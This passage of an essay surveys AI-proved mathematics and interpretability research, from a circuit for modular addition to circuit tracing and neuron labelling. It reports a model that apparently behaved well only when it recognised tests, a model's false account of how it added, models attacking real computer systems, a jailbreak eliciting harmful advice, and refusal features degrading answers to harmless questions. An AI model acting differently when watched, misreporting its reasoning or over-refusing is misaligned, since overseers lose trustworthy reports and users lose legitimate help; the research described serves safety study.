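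The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis concerns functions that describe how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

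Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ, as Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into one number. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computing the determinant of a large grid takes a modest number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

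People built these machines without understanding them, and at first they didn't understand the proofs either. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost all of the proofs were apparently not yet understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said she couldn't read the paper on it without help from AI. She found a strange new code in it that researchers on the problem had not thought of.

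People can trust a proof checked by Lean without understanding the machine that wrote it, because Lean accepts or rejects each step regardless of its source. Nobody has a similar way to check whether a machine gives honest advice or would behave well if nobody could stop it.

### Two sets of forecasts

Hanson was right that designing a mind from a theory would be hard, but wrong to treat copying a brain as the main alternative. Trained networks were proving famous conjectures while neuroscientists still couldn't emulate a worm, so Goertzel was right to bet on computer scientists.

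Trained networks have shown that people can build a powerful AI without a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky claimed that understanding should come first, but he never quite said that building one without a theory was impossible. He did say that people who use an opaque method have no good reason to expect success by any particular date, which was a fair criticism in 2008. In 2020, however, researchers at OpenAI found that over a wide range, each tenfold increase in computing cut a language model's loss by about 11%. They had no theory to explain the figure, but companies could use it to estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

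People can't tell from a lower loss what else the model will be able to do, or what it will try to do, so Yudkowsky's worry about safety remains. Whether they can resolve it depends on how well they can explain the model after it is built.

### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete explanation so far is of a small network that adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add as a clock does, starting again from 0 when the total reaches a fixed number. In their main experiment that number was 113, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest.

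At first the network memorised the training sums, getting those right and the others wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it rather suddenly became nearly perfect on sums it had not been trained on. Researchers call this "grokking". By then the network was clearly doing something more general than remembering, but it had over 200,000 weights and nothing to explain what they did.

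Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Waves suggest a circle. Imagine a dial on which each number n sits at n × k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine. Writing w for 2πk/113, it looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the two inputs a and b, and then combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

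cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This turns the dial by a and then by b. Next, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c with the highest score is a + b, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

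With one dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998 because it is eight away from 37, and eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn of 113. The main network therefore used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 about 1.4.

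The team checked this explanation by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made it much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others at once cut the loss by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. When the team replaced the network's final scores with the weighted sum of five cosines from their explanation, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value.

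This explanation passes Lillicrap and Kording's test, since a programmer could use it to write an equally good adder without any training. It also suggests what Jonas and Kording's standard analyses of a microprocessor lacked. Nanda's team knew the network was adding, guessed how, and then removed whole frequencies, each of which had a role in the procedure. Disabling neurons one at a time would have made the procedure much harder to find.

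The team also used the explanation to trace how the network had learned, by testing saved copies from earlier in training with only the five frequencies and then without them. The network memorised for about 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circular method. The sudden improvement came only after about 9,400 passes, as the network lost what it had memorised. The learning rule steadily pushed the weights towards small values, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

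People would like that kind of warning about a dangerous ability in a large model. But the measurements require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they explain the jump in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would happen, and they did much of the work by hand.

Multiplication took much longer to explain than addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up, had already pointed out that breaking signals into waves of different frequencies suits only addition. Networks that learned to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers suspected a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the analysis had only made the method look messy. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does.

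Take arithmetic modulo 7, where each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3. For example, 6 is 3³, because 27 leaves a remainder of 6, and 4 is 3⁴, because 81 leaves a remainder of 4. To multiply 6 by 4, the network can add the exponents to get 7, subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps, and read off 3¹, or 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3. The weights had been available for anyone to read, but it took three years for someone to analyze them in the right way, even though mathematicians understand the task completely.

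### Tracing a large model

For a large language model, nobody can write down the task so briefly. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a method called circuit tracing, which explains one answer at a time. As *WASD* (2026) describes it, the researcher first makes a replacement model that behaves approximately like the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. These parts, called features, might respond to mentions of Texas or to the last digit of a number. The researcher then draws a graph of how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula for each arrow:

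A = a × w

Here a is how active the first feature is, and w is how strongly it influences the second. If a is 3 and w is 0.5, the first feature adds 1.5 to the second.

Anthropic's researchers used this to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That explanation was wrong, but nobody could have discovered this from the answer, because both methods give 95.

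The researchers reported that tracing gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graph left out part of the computation. They chose the prompts, and most were short, so the result doesn't mean anyone can explain a quarter of what the model does.

Reading the graphs was also slow. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all earlier circuit tracing depended on people inspecting examples to decide what each feature was for. The paper's program groups the features and has a language model describe each group. It reproduced understandable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed, and found groups of features behind a trick that gets a small Llama model to give harmful advice.

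The explanation for a narrow behaviour can be quite good. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to chance. They traced the drop to features for detecting harm and for refusing, which together stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, so that feature accounts for most of the loss. The result covers only this behaviour, in a single model and on a single type of question.

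### A theory of learning

Lillicrap and Kording suspected that people would find compact rules for how a mind learns, but not for the finished mind. Simon and colleagues are trying to find such rules for networks. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", after the branch of physics that predicts how objects move. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, not missing information, since researchers know the learning rule exactly and can record every weight at every step.

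One case that mathematicians can solve is the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. Take two layers with one weight each, u and v. The network multiplies its input by u × v and has to learn to multiply by some number s instead. If u and v start out small and equal, their product p grows at the rate

2p(s − p)

At first p grows slowly because it is tiny, then it speeds up, and it stops growing when it reaches s. If p starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to s after about 3.5 units of time when s is 1, and after about 6.2 when s is 0.5. A larger network of this kind learns many patterns at once, and it learns the strong ones first. It seems to learn each one suddenly, even though the equation describes continuous change.

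The theory has begun to help engineers divide their computing between a bigger model and more data, and choose settings for a large model by testing small ones. Simon and colleagues admit that understanding is still primitive. They don't intend the theory to describe everything, and compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. A theory of averages could predict how quickly a model learns without revealing what it has learned about deceiving people. Simon and colleagues look to interpretability for that, comparing it to biology and their own subject to physics.

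### How the researchers rate their progress

Breeders and porcelain makers succeeded long before anyone could explain what they had made, so Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes too far in calling people's lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". However, neither group made anything that could reason about its makers. Amodei thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track towards something like a precise MRI scanner for AI.

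Some interpretability researchers became less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda wrote that progress towards complete reverse engineering had disappointed them. They had worked for much of 2024 on the sparse autoencoder, a method that rewrites a network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method leaves errors that show no sign of going away. Removing a part of a network to see what it does is also unreliable, because other parts may make up for the loss, as they can in a brain. Modern systems also reason at length and use other software, so explaining one step explains much less of what they do.

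The team didn't rule out complete reverse engineering in the long run, but they thought partial understanding was already useful. Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave on existing tests, and researchers suspected that it recognised them. They found a pattern of activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what else the model was doing.

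Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can't rely on reading it. Another is that models have done things that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems.

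These teams changed direction partly because the need had become urgent, so the change doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata says he thinks the field gave up on it too soon. Early researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack many concepts into the same neurons and that nobody could study the neurons directly. Cammarata, who helped produce some of that evidence, now believes they misread it. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself". The combination would seem arbitrary only to someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop.

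In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons. In a preliminary check of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting strong positive and negative activity separately) and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) found the work convincing but noted that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to companies' private models.

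If the estimate holds up, researchers understand the details much better than before. But knowing what each neuron responds to is still a long way from knowing how millions of them together produce an argument or a lie.

The labels already have some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than programs trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model.

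### Compared with an emulation

Engineers can read and change every weight in a trained network, and they can save the network and run it again from the same point. Goertzel wanted this kind of access to an uploaded brain. Researchers have had this access to trained networks for years. They have completely explained a network that does addition, but only parts of a large model.

In some ways network researchers have had an easier job than Goertzel's researchers would. They know exactly how each artificial neuron computes its output, whereas researchers with an emulation might never be sure they had the right rule for each type of cell. If the emulation behaved oddly, they would have to work out whether the copying had introduced the fault or the person already had it. Network researchers can also watch a machine learn, as Nanda and Cammarata did, and retrain it on different data, whereas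 a scan of an adult brain doesn't record how that brain developed in childhood.

An emulation would at least be a familiar kind of mind. A language model's answers sound like a person's, but treating it as a person can be misleading. Its description of carrying the one, for example, did not match how it did the addition. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a decision, so researchers would have to check an emulation's statements about itself too.

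In both cases, people can change a machine before they can explain it. Hanson imagined people modifying uploads by trial and error. Companies already work this way when they train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then test whether it can still answer questions. Shone and Dunlap looked inside models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.
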